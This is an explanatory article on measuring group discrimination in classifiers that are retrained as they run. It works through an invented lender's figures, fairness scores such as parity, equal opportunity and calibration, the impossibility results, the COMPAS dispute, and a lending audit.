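# Measuring group discrimination in classifiers that are updated as they run

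## Classifiers that keep learning while they decide

A binary classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. Banks, employers and public bodies use these programs to decide what to grant or refuse people, and researchers have studied whether the programs treat groups differently, and by how much. Most early studies examined a classifier once, on a fixed set of past cases. But many classifiers are retrained on new cases every month, every day or after every decision, so the amount of discrimination can change over time. A classifier that treated men and women alike in January may no longer do so in June, even though nobody intended the change.

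### A classifier and a lender

The program receives facts about each case, called features. For a loan, these might be income, debts and years in the present job. From them it computes a score, usually an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. The operator sets a threshold, and applicants whose scores reach it get the loan. If the threshold is 0.7, an applicant who scores 0.74 gets the loan and one who scores 0.66 is refused. A higher threshold means fewer bad loans but more refusals of people who would have repaid. The label is the true outcome that the classifier tries to predict, here repayment. It differs from the decision, since a refused applicant may well have been a good borrower. Training adjusts the numbers inside the program until its scores fit the labels of past cases.

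A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids unequal treatment. According to Kamiran and Calders's *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2012), the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. Lending is a convenient example because lenders have had to think about discrimination for longer than most. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), which draws on 35 interviews with people in and around the industry, reports that financial institutions under fair lending laws have run algorithmic fairness programmes for decades.

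Suppose, then, an invented lender that knows which of two groups each applicant belongs to. In one month it receives 1,000 applications, 600 from group A and 400 from group B, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 360 | 160 | 520 |
| Would not repay | 240 | 240 | 480 |
| Accepted | 300 | 120 | 420 |
| Accepted and repay | 270 | 108 | 378 |
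| Accepted and do not repay | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Refused | 300 | 280 | 580 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 90 | 52 | 142 |
| Refused, would not have repaid | 210 | 228 | 438 |

The lender decided correctly in 378 + 438 = 816 cases, an overall accuracy of 81.6%. Accepting everybody would have given 52%. The base rate, meaning the share of a group whose true label is positive, is 60% in group A and 40% in group B. The lender accepted 50% of group A and 30% of group B, so A is called the favoured group and B the disadvantaged group. These names refer only to which group had the higher rate of good decisions at the start, and don't yet imply anything about whether the difference is justified.

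Accuracy helps little with that last matter. It is 80% for group A (480 of 600) and 84% for group B (336 of 400), so the classifier is right more often about the group that gets loans less often. Several other comparisons of the two columns are possible, and they do not all agree. A real lender also could not fill in the last two rows, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

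### Why leaving the attribute out does not settle it

Deleting the protected attribute from the data may not stop a classifier from discriminating, because other features, usually called proxies, carry some of the same information. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) gives postcodes, surnames and occupations as examples from lending. *Fairness-enhancing interventions in stream classification* (Iosifidis, Tran and Ntoutsi, 2019) cites a Bloomberg report on Amazon's same-day delivery. Amazon's model used location but not race, and the service left out predominantly black ZIP codes.

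*Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, gives a hypothetical example using New York credit records with no column for race. A quarter of all the city's applicants are in the bad credit class, but 95% of those from one neighbourhood are. According to census data, 80% of the people in that neighbourhood are black. Even if all the remaining 5% of applicants were black, they would make up only 5/80, or 6.25%, of the neighbourhood's black applicants, so at least 93.75% of its black applicants must be in the bad class. Anyone with a census table can work this out, even though the credit records don't include race. This pattern is called redlining, after the old practice of drawing red lines on a map around neighbourhoods with large minority populations.

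The same thing can happen without any single tell-tale feature. In Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, the mechanism comes down to two equations:

Y = X + ε₁ and S = X + ε₂

Here Y is the outcome, S is the protected attribute, X is an ordinary feature, and the two ε terms are independent noise. Once X is known, S adds nothing to the prediction of Y. Y and S are still correlated, because both depend on X. If X has variance 1 and each noise term has variance 0.25, the correlation between Y and S is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

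The effect of deleting the protected attribute varies considerably in practice. Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree on four data sets, with and without the attribute, and compared how often each group received the positive prediction. On US census records, where the task was to predict high income, the difference between men and women was 16.48 percentage points with sex in the data and 16.65 without it. On German credit data, the difference between groups fell only from 11.09 to 9.32 points, but on the Dutch census of 2001 it fell from 34.91 to 17.92. Deleting the column can therefore help, but an operator cannot know beforehand how much it will help, if at all.

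Training can also widen a difference that the data already contain. Kamishima and colleagues recount an experiment in which about 30% of men and 11% of women in the data had high incomes, a difference of 0.19. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats each feature as separate evidence and multiplies the probabilities, produced a difference of 0.34 in its predictions. The difference was still 0.28 after the researchers removed gender. They attribute this to learning methods favouring general patterns over rare ones, as women with high incomes were rare in the data.

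The presence of proxies does not by itself prove unequal decisions, though some recent work comes close to treating it as proof. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) tried to predict the gender of 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card clients from the other columns. They reached a ROC-AUC of at best 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Credit limit and the latest bill were among the informative financial columns. These columns revealed gender only modestly, and the study's predictions of default differed very little between men and women. To learn whether proxies lead to unequal decisions, the operator has to compare the decisions across groups, which requires the attribute it may have deleted. Sharma notes that lenders rarely observe this attribute and usually estimate it from other information.

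### Test, then train

Everything so far also applies to a classifier that never changes. A classifier that keeps learning is usually evaluated by test-then-train, also called prequential (short for "predictive sequential") evaluation. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) traces the idea to the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984. For the lender, it works as follows.

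1. An application arrives, with its features but no label.
2. The current model computes a score, and the lender compares it with the threshold, decides, and stores the prediction.
3. The label arrives: the borrower has repaid or has not.
4. The lender compares the label with the stored prediction and adds the result to its running record.
5. The lender uses the case to update the model, and the new version handles the next application.

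The order of the last two steps ensures that the model is tested on each case before it is trained on it, so the record never includes a prediction about a case the model had already been trained on. With a fixed dataset, researchers get the same protection by holding some of the data back. Kamiran and Calders, for instance, split theirs into ten parts and tested on each part in turn. Such a split can train a model on later cases and test it on earlier ones, which is harmless only if the data don't change over time.

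The update in step 5 can be very small. In logistic regression, a common scoring method, each feature x has a weight w, and a simple update after one case is

w ← w + η(y − p)x

where p is the predicted probability, y is the label (1 for repaid, 0 for not) and η sets the size of the step. Take an applicant with a score of 0.70 who defaults. With η = 0.1, a feature whose value is 1 loses 0.07 of weight. If that feature marks a district where most residents belong to group B, one person's default has slightly lowered the score of the next applicant from the district. Nothing in the formula refers to groups.

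An operator can update the model after every case or after each chunk, a block of consecutive cases processed together. Updating per case works well when data arrives quickly and memory is limited. In *A Retrospective of the Tutorial on Opportunities and Challenges*, Kulbach, Cazzonelli and colleagues (2024) list the standard requirements for such a model: it must look at each case at most once, work within limited time and memory, be ready to predict at any moment, and adapt to change. They also mention that the bank BNP Paribas adopted River, a Python library for this kind of learning, for uses including credit risk scoring. A model updated in chunks reacts more slowly, but the operator can inspect each chunk before the model learns from it. Iosifidis and colleagues used chunks of 1,000 cases, the same number the lender handles in a month, and found that chunk size had no clear effect on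 their results apart from running time.

The choice also affects what a monthly figure describes. If the lender updates once a month, a single model made all 1,000 decisions, and the 81.6% describes that model. If the lender updates after every case, the figure is an average over up to 1,000 slightly different models, some of which made only one decision.

Methods also differ in how much they retain from earlier cases. Of the four that Iosifidis and colleagues tested, naive Bayes and the Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows as cases come in) never discard what they have learned. A third combines several trees and replaces old ones with new ones, and the fourth, nearest neighbours, predicts from the previous chunk alone. Two lenders with identical applicants but different methods could therefore have quite different models after a year.

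### Labels that arrive late

Step 3 assumes that the label becomes available shortly after the case, as do Zhang and Ntoutsi (2019), in *FAHT*, and Iosifidis and colleagues. This assumption is standard, and according to *Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams* (2018), most adaptive learning methods need the label immediately. It is reasonable for a click on an advertisement but clearly not for a loan, and Prati and de Faria describe immediate labels as generally unrealistic in practice.

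A common way to handle labels that arrive late is to keep cases in a queue. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) describes a queue that stores each case's features, its arrival time and the prediction made on arrival. When the label comes, the case leaves the queue and the model trains on it, but the case is scored on the original prediction, because that was the one in effect when the decision was made. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) describes another method, interleaved chunks, which stores cases in a block until their labels arrive, then tests and retrains the model on the block.

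Neither arrangement gives the model more recent information. If the lender learns each outcome after twelve months and every month resembles the one in the table, 5,040 accepted loans have no known outcome yet at any time, and the newest loan the model has learned from is a year old.

### Concept drift

A year-old lesson would do no harm in a world that stood still. Concept drift is a change over time in the population or in how features relate to labels. Prati and de Faria separate three kinds of change, and reserve the name for the last of them:

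- Covariate shift is a change in the features, P(X): a new advertisement brings in younger applicants.
- Prior shift is a change in how common each label is, P(Y): a recession lowers the share of people who repay.
- Concept drift in the narrow sense is a change in P(Y | X), the chance of each label given the features: rents rise, and an income that used to be enough for repayment no longer is.

Zhang and Ntoutsi use the term more broadly, for any change in the joint distribution of features and labels. The broad sense is more useful for comparing groups, since any of the three changes can affect one group but not the other.

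Drift also makes simple measures hard to interpret. In the table, the lender accepts 378 of the 520 applicants who would repay (72.7%) and refuses 438 of the 480 who would not (91.25%), so its accuracy is 81.6%. If a recession lowers the share who would repay from 52% to 40% and those two rates stay the same, accuracy rises to 0.40 × 72.7% + 0.60 × 91.25%, or about 83.8%. The model has not changed. Accuracy rises because applicants who would not repay, whom the model classifies more accurately, have become more common.

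An adaptive model responds to drift in the population by moving its decision boundary, the line in feature space between acceptance and refusal. Iosifidis and colleagues point out that moving the boundary to recover accuracy can make the model less fair. They give the example of migration into and within the European Union, which changed the non-native population and could also change the extent of racial discrimination in the labour market.

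### Where the subject came from

The study of discrimination in data mining began with Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*. They focused mainly on detecting discriminatory rules in records of decisions such as credit approvals, and showed that removing the discriminatory attributes is not enough when the remaining data can be combined with background knowledge. Calders and Verwer (2010), in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, set out to build classifiers whose predictions do not depend on the protected attribute. One of their methods changes the probability of a positive decision, another trains a separate model for each group and balances them, and the third estimates the unbiased label as a hidden variable.

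The work described so far concerned fixed datasets. Research moved to data streams in 2019, with papers by Iosifidis and colleagues and by Zhang and Ntoutsi. Each paper claims to be the first of its kind to the best of its authors' knowledge, though Eirini Ntoutsi is an author of both. Later work includes *Continuous Fair SMOTE* (2025).

Neither of the 2019 papers had a real stream of decisions, so both used US census records, in which the label is a person's income rather than an institution's decision. Zhang and Ntoutsi put the records in random order, which removes any drift they might have contained. Iosifidis and colleagues kept the order of the file. Because they lacked suitable data, they also generated 200,000 artificial cases with 20 drifts inserted at random points, and these cases gave the first results on fairness under known drift.

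## Choosing a discrimination score

A discrimination score is a number that compares how a classifier treats two groups, with 0 meaning no difference. The invented lender accepts group A more often than group B, but accepted applicants from the two groups repay equally often. A score that compares acceptance rates can therefore be large while one that compares repayment rates among accepted applicants is 0. Whether the lender discriminates, and by how much, depends on the score, so an operator has to choose one before measuring anything.

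### Five scores for one lender

Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the lender accepts an applicant, and Y = 1 that the applicant would repay. P(Ŷ = 1 | A) is then the share of group A that the lender accepts, and P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) is the same share among those members of group A who would repay. Five common scores are:

- parity gap: P(Ŷ = 1 | A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | B)
- selection ratio: P(Ŷ = 1 | B) ÷ P(Ŷ = 1 | A)
- equal-opportunity gap: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, B)
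- false-positive gap: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, B)
- precision gap: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A) − P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, B)

The lender's counts give these values:

| Score | Group A | Group B | Result | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | 300/600 = 0.50 | 120/400 = 0.30 | 0.20 | None |
| Selection ratio | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | None |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 270/360 = 0.75 | 108/160 = 0.675 | 0.075 | Accepted and refused |
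| False-positive gap | 30/240 = 0.125 | 12/240 = 0.05 | 0.075 | Accepted and refused |
| Precision gap | 270/300 = 0.90 | 108/120 = 0.90 | 0 | Accepted only |

A selection ratio of 1 means no difference, so subtracting the ratio from 1 gives a discrimination score in the sense above, here 0.40. The ratio is popular because a value below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact in US employment law, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains.

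*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. Its stricter criterion, equalized odds, adds equal false-positive rates, so that people who would not repay also have equal chances across groups. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) allows some tolerance and counts equalized odds as satisfied when each of these two chances differs between groups by at most a chosen ε. The lender passes with ε = 0.08 and fails with ε = 0.05.

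The last column of the table often determines which score to use. A lender can compute the parity gap on the day it makes its decisions, provided it knows each applicant's group. It can compute the precision gap only after accepted borrowers repay or default. The equal-opportunity and false-positive gaps depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender never observes.

### The parity gap and its relatives

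The name "discrimination score" originally meant only the parity gap. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, traces the name to Calders and Verwer's 2010 paper on naive Bayes classifiers, and some authors call it the CV score, after their initials. This is the score that rose from 0.19 to 0.34 in the income experiment that Kamishima and colleagues recounted. Calders and Verwer left the labels out because, according to their abstract, reprinted in TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020), it is natural to want predictions independent of a protected attribute when the process that produced the labels was biased.

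The parity gap is also the width of the range in which the lender's overall acceptance rate could lie if the mix of applicants changed but the acceptance rate for each group stayed the same. If group B makes up a share b of applicants, the overall rate is 0.50 − 0.20b. This is 42% at present and could lie anywhere between 50% (nobody from group B applies) and 30% (only group B applies), a range of 20 percentage points. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove the general result, along with a matching one for the equal-opportunity gap.

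The parity gap has to shrink when a lender accepts nearly everybody or nearly nobody, even if it ranks applicants exactly as before. Žliobaitė's *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (2015) corrects for this by dividing the gap by the largest value it could take at the same acceptance rate. To find that value for the lender, imagine that it makes the same 420 loans but serves all of group A before anyone from group B. It would accept 420 of 600 people in group A and nobody in group B, a gap of 0.70. The normalised difference is therefore 0.20/0.70, or about 0.29. For an overall acceptance rate r and a favoured group that makes up a share a of all applicants, the maximum is

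d_max = min( r/a , (1 − r)/(1 − a) )

In the lender's case the two terms are 0.42/0.6 = 0.70 and 0.58/0.4 = 1.45.

Normalising the gap for the overall positive rate can reverse a conclusion. In US census records, where the positive label is a high income, the gap between men and women in the labels was 19.9 percentage points. Žliobaitė trained a logistic regression without sex as an input, and the gap in its predictions was 17.6 points, which seemed to be an improvement. But the model predicted a high income for 20.1% of the records, while 24.7% had that label. The normalised gap rose from 54.4% in the labels to 59.6% in the predictions.

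Her survey tests several measures on artificial data with a known amount of discrimination, using 10,000 cases per run and 100 runs per setting. The normalised difference recovered the true amount at every balance of groups and outcomes she tried. The parity gap did badly in unbalanced populations. If 90% of people belong to the disadvantaged group and the classifier accepts 90% of everybody, the gap is only 0.11 even when the classifier accepts everyone in the favoured group first, because it still accepts 80 of every 90 people in the other group.

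Žliobaitė recommends against ratios altogether. Acceptance rates of 5% and 3% give the same selection ratio, 0.60, as the lender's 50% and 30%, though the difference affects a tenth as many people. The ratio also depends on whether it compares acceptances or refusals. With acceptance rates of 95% and 85%, the selection ratio is 0.89, which looks harmless, but the lender refuses group B three times as often as group A.

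Her preference for the normalised difference is sound for comparing two classifiers, or one classifier at two thresholds. It is less clearly right for measuring how many people a gap affects. A lender that accepts 99% of applicants can rank them very badly and still refuse very few, and the plain parity gap reflects how few it refuses.

### Allowing for legitimate differences

Part of a parity gap may come from a factor that the lender can legitimately consider. Conditional parity compares acceptance rates only among people who are alike in that factor. The standard example, which Baumeister and colleagues repeat, is a university where men and women tend to apply to different departments. The university can appear unfair overall even if each department admits men and women at equal rates.

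Suppose the lender regards time in the present job as a legitimate reason, and its applications divide as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with two years or more in the job | 60% | 30% |
| Acceptance rate among them | 70% | 65% |
| Share with less than two years | 40% | 70% |
| Acceptance rate among them | 20% | 15% |

These rates reproduce the totals: 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.50 for group A, and 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.30 for group B. The survey by Žliobaitė gives a formula for dividing the gap. Within each segment z, average the acceptance rates of the two groups to get r*(z). The explained part of the gap is then the sum over segments of

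r*(z) × [P(z | A) − P(z | B)]

For the lender, the explained difference is 0.675 × 0.30 − 0.175 × 0.30 = 0.15. The unexplained difference is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05, which matches group A's five-point lead in both rows.

The unexplained difference depends on what counts as a legitimate basis for segmenting applicants, and no formula can settle that. If the lender had segmented by neighbourhood in a segregated city, the difference could be zero even if the lender refused every applicant from the black neighbourhood. Žliobaitė makes the same objection to the consistency measure, which compares each person's decision with the decisions for the most similar people. If they all live in the same redlined district, the decisions are perfectly consistent. She still holds that one should never use the plain scores on a mixed population, and that the operator must justify its choice of segments.

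### Calibration

The discrimination scores so far compare decisions, whereas calibration concerns the estimated probabilities behind them. A classifier is calibrated within groups if 80% of the people it scores at 0.8 in each group repay, and likewise for every other score. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a slightly weaker definition, which requires only that people with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups.

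Calibration resembles equal precision, but neither guarantees the other. A calibrated classifier might give accepted applicants one of two scores, 0.80 or 0.95. If half of the accepted applicants in group A and a fifth of those in group B have the higher score, precision is 87.5% in group A and 83% in group B. The invented lender has equal precision without calibration. Its precision is 90% in both groups, but 30% of the people it refused in group A would have repaid (90 of 300), compared with 19% in group B (52 of 280). Its decisions are therefore not calibrated when treated as a two-valued score.

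A classifier can be calibrated and still be grossly unfair. Suppose the lender still scored group A individually but gave every applicant from group B the group's base rate, 0.40. Group B's scores would be correct on average, but with a threshold of 0.7 the lender would refuse the whole group, including the 160 people who would repay. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that redlining works in much the same way. A bank that scores people by ZIP code alone, and ignores income and credit history, can have perfectly calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy applicants from poorer areas.

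### Why the scores cannot all be zero

An operator has to choose among discrimination scores because, when base rates differ between groups, it is arithmetically impossible to bring every score to zero except in special cases.

Let p be a group's base rate, TPR its true-positive rate (the share of people accepted among those who would repay) and FPR its false-positive rate. In a group of N people the lender makes N × p × TPR good loans and N × (1 − p) × FPR bad ones. If PPV stands for precision, the ratio of bad loans to good ones is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal and solving for FPR gives Chouldechova's identity:

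FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A the right-hand side is 1.5 × 0.111 × 0.75 = 0.125, and for group B it is 0.667 × 0.111 × 0.675 = 0.05, as in the table. The middle factor is the same for both groups because their precision is the same, but the first factor is more than twice as large for group A. If the lender raised group B's true-positive rate to 0.75 and kept its precision at 0.90, group B's false-positive rate would be about 0.056, still far below group A's 0.125.

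*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two exceptions, equal base rates and a perfect classifier. The identity also allows an imperfect classifier if its precision is 1 in both groups. Both false-positive rates are then zero whatever the base rates, so the few lenders that never make a bad loan can equalise all three quantities even if they refuse many good applicants.

Parity conflicts with equalized odds for a related reason. A group's acceptance rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. When both rates are equal across groups, the parity gap becomes

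(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR)

When two groups have the same true and false positive rates, the parity gap is zero only if their base rates are equal or if applicants who would repay are no more likely to be accepted than those who would not, which makes the classifier useless. If the lender had given group B the same true and false positive rates as group A, 0.75 and 0.125, it would have accepted 120 applicants from group B who would repay and 30 who would not. The parity gap would have been 0.125, and group B's precision would have fallen to 80%.

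The lender also cannot combine parity with equal precision by accepting more of group B. Accepting half the group at 90% precision requires 180 people who would repay, and there are only 160. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarizes the earlier literature as showing that any two of parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when base rates differ.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves the theorem for probability scores. Three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates: calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for people in the positive class, and likewise for people in the negative class.

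A short argument shows why. Call the average score of people who would repay m₁, and that of people who would not m₀. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ = p, or

m₀ = p/(1 − p) × (1 − m₁)

This means m₀ = 1.5 × (1 − m₁) for group A and m₀ = 0.667 × (1 − m₁) for group B. If m₀ and m₁ are each the same in both groups, the only solution is m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, which is perfect prediction. With equal base rates, the two equations are the same and the conflict disappears. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that it applies equally to human judges.

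They also prove an approximate version: a classifier that nearly meets all three conditions must be close to one of the two exceptions. How much this matters depends on how large a difference one will tolerate. The lender could bring the equal-opportunity, false-positive and precision gaps all below 0.05 by accepting 16 more people from group B, though only 8 of them would repay. The group's true-positive rate would then be 0.725, its false-positive rate 0.083 and its precision 0.853.

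Better prediction makes such compromises easier. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) derives an identity in which higher accuracy reduces the total unfairness to be divided among the criteria. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead models people as responding to the decision rule. Equal error rates and equal precision can then hold together, even between groups that face quite different costs. That result applies to a rule designed with people's responses in mind, so it offers little to an operator who measures an existing classifier on last month's applicants.

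### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known dispute over discrimination scores concerned COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that high-risk defendants of both races reoffended at similar rates. Other critics of the report showed that the risk scores were calibrated. A positive prediction from COMPAS counts against the defendant, so a false positive harms them, whereas a false positive in lending is a loan that the borrower fails to repay.

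Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found both sides' figures correct. The reoffending rate was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants. Her identity shows that when these rates differ, a score with equal precision for both groups must have some difference in error rates. She also shows that this difference can be harmful, because if a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty, the gap in false-positive rates directly produces a gap in penalties between black and white defendants who would not have reoffended.

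The best choice of score can depend on how the prediction is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false-negative rates for a screening test that leads to a further check, equal false-positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician compares with a single threshold. Chouldechova considers parity suitable for hiring or admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but sees little reason to use it in predicting crime.

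### The case against parity

Parity does not depend on who is qualified. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The invented lender could close its parity gap by approving 80 people at random from the 280 it refused in group B. About 15 of them would repay and 65 would default, and precision in group B would drop from 90% to 61%. The parity gap would be zero, but the 65 people with a new default on record probably would not have benefited.

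Their other objection is that parity rules out a flawless classifier. A lender that accepted exactly those who would repay would accept 60% of group A and 40% of group B, giving a selection ratio of 0.67 and a parity gap of 0.20. The real lender has the same gap but makes 184 mistakes a month, so the gap cannot be used to tell the two lenders apart.

Hardt and colleagues tested the criteria on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, choosing the most profitable thresholds that each criterion allows. Equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the maximum profit and parity kept 69.8%. A single threshold for all races kept 99.3%, but among people who would not default, it made qualifying much harder for black people than for white people.

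Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, argues for statistical parity on the practical grounds that it needs no reliable record of true outcomes and that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. He still advises checking whether base rates differ between groups before relying on parity.

### The case against label-based scores

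A score that uses labels can miss discrimination if the labels themselves are biased. Suppose the training data recorded loan officers' past approvals instead of repayment, and the officers had approved all 360 good applicants in group A but only 120 of the 160 in group B. A classifier that copied them perfectly would have an equal-opportunity gap of zero measured against their approvals. Measured against repayment, its true-positive rates would be 100% for group A and 75% for group B. The parity gap would be 0.30, which would at least draw attention to group B.

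Kamiran and Calders studied the case where the training data are themselves discriminatory. Žliobaitė objects that comparing prediction errors between groups would not detect this discrimination, because a classifier that perfectly reproduces biased records makes no errors when scored against them. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of arrests for minor drug offences, which police make at different rates among black and white people who commit the same offence. The objection has less force in lending than in hiring or policing, because whether someone repaid a loan is more objective than whether an officer approved of them.

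Parity measures can also miss discrimination. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data until the base rates were equal. Standard measures then indicated parity, but data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

### One table, two lenders

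Even with correct labels, the counts in a table may not show whether a lender holds both groups to the same standard. Suppose that every applicant the invented lender accepted had a 90% chance of repaying, every refused applicant in group A had a 30% chance, and every refused applicant in group B had about a 19% chance. In that case, the lender applied one threshold, 0.7, to everybody. Now suppose instead that 40 of the refused applicants in group B had an 80% chance and the other 240 had about an 8% chance. In that case, the lender refused 40 people it would have accepted from group A. Both cases produce the same table, so any score computed from the table has the same value in both.

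Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Unequal treatment happens at the margin, where the lender decides on borderline applicants, while error rates average over everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that differences in error rates reflect how risk varies within each group more than the quality of the decisions. They favour estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to all. They found that one could equalise false-positive rates in the Broward County data by making black defendants' risk scores barely better than random, but judges would then be choosing which black defendants to detain largely by chance rather than by risk.

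Hardt and colleagues give a similar warning, though they take the opposite side. They construct two situations. In one, the best score depends directly on group membership; in the other, it depends only on a feature such as wealth. The joint distribution of label, group and score is identical in both, so no test based on those three can distinguish them. They therefore treat a violation of their own criterion as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness.

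The two camps disagree about who should bear the burden of uncertain predictions. Under a single threshold, it falls on creditworthy people in a group that the lender predicts poorly, because too few of them reach the threshold. Hardt and colleagues want it to fall on the lender, which would give the lender a reason to collect better information. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that error rates differ even when predictions are equally good. In the Broward County data, the risk scores separated reoffenders from others about as well among black defendants as among white ones, yet the false-positive rates differed greatly.

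### An audit of 79,251 loans

Comparing a lender's profits across groups can avoid the problem of infra-marginality. If a lender estimates risk correctly and prices each loan accordingly, riskier borrowers pay more interest, and loans to different groups should earn about the same. A group whose loans earn more is paying too much for its risk. This test goes back to the economist Gary Becker. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) applied it to a large US online platform that approves and prices personal loans automatically.

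The data included the repayment records of 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and every variable in the platform's risk model. US lenders are not allowed to collect the race or gender of such borrowers, so the platform had inferred race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. So Black borrowers and men had received favourable prices relative to their risk, and women had paid too much.

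In the study by Coots and colleagues, the pattern does not seem to come from the platform accepting lower returns from safer borrowers, because it set higher return targets for Black borrowers and men and lost a larger share of its money on them. Differences in how borrowers shop for loans do not seem to explain the pattern either, since a simulation in which everyone took the first offer produced similar gaps.

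The likely cause was miscalibration. The platform withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same variables, without race or gender. The substitute underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The platform's own scores may differ from the substitute's, but its prices suggest the same errors. At any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. The test covers only pricing, so a lender that refused minority applicants at random but priced the remaining loans correctly would pass it.

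Adding race and gender to the substitute model corrected the calibration but barely changed overall performance, with the area under the ROC curve rising from 0.665 to 0.667. An operator who watched only that figure would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The corrected model would have lowered approval rates by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and raised them by 1.5 points for women. If Black applicants already had the lower approval rate, better calibration would widen the parity gap.

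The platform could not lawfully use such a model. According to Coots and colleagues, US fair-lending law prohibits price differences between groups that creditworthiness does not explain, and it also prohibits the use of race and gender that would remove them. For such cases, Žliobaitė proposes using the protected attribute in training but not as an input to the finished model. That cannot in general repair this kind of miscalibration. If men and women with identical records default at different rates, a model whose only inputs are their records must still give them the same score.

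Criminal justice systems have sometimes taken a different approach. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that Wisconsin uses separate risk assessments for men and women, a practice its Supreme Court has upheld.

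## Computing the score over a stream of decisions

The tables so far describe one month of lending. A lender that keeps making decisions must also choose which of them to count. It can score each month separately, score only the most recent decisions, give older decisions less weight, or count every decision since the first day. These choices can lead to opposite verdicts on the same lender, even if everyone uses the parity gap.

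### Counting from the start

The cumulative score needs four counters: the number of applicants from each group, n_A and n_B, and the number accepted from each, a_A and a_B. When someone from group B applies, the lender adds one to n_B, and also adds one to a_B if it accepts them. The cumulative parity gap is a_A/n_A − a_B/n_B, which is 0.20 after the first month. *Online Decision Trees with Fairness* (Zhang and Zhao, 2020) defines the gap this way, using the numbers granted and rejected in each group.

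Iosifidis, Zhang and Ntoutsi (2021), in *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams*, add a constant l to each denominator:

cumulative parity gap = a_A/(n_A + l) − a_B/(n_B + l)

Their cumulative equal-opportunity gap has the same form but counts only people whose label is positive. If q is the number of such people in a group and g the number of them accepted, then

cumulative equal-opportunity gap = g_A/(q_A + l) − g_B/(q_B + l)

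If l is ignored, the lender's value after one month is again 0.075. A third definition, predictive equality, compares the rates of correct refusals among people who would not repay. It gives 210/240 − 228/240 = −0.075, the false-positive gap with its sign reversed. All three definitions use the decision made by the model in use at the time, so a cumulative score describes all the models used so far, not just the latest one.

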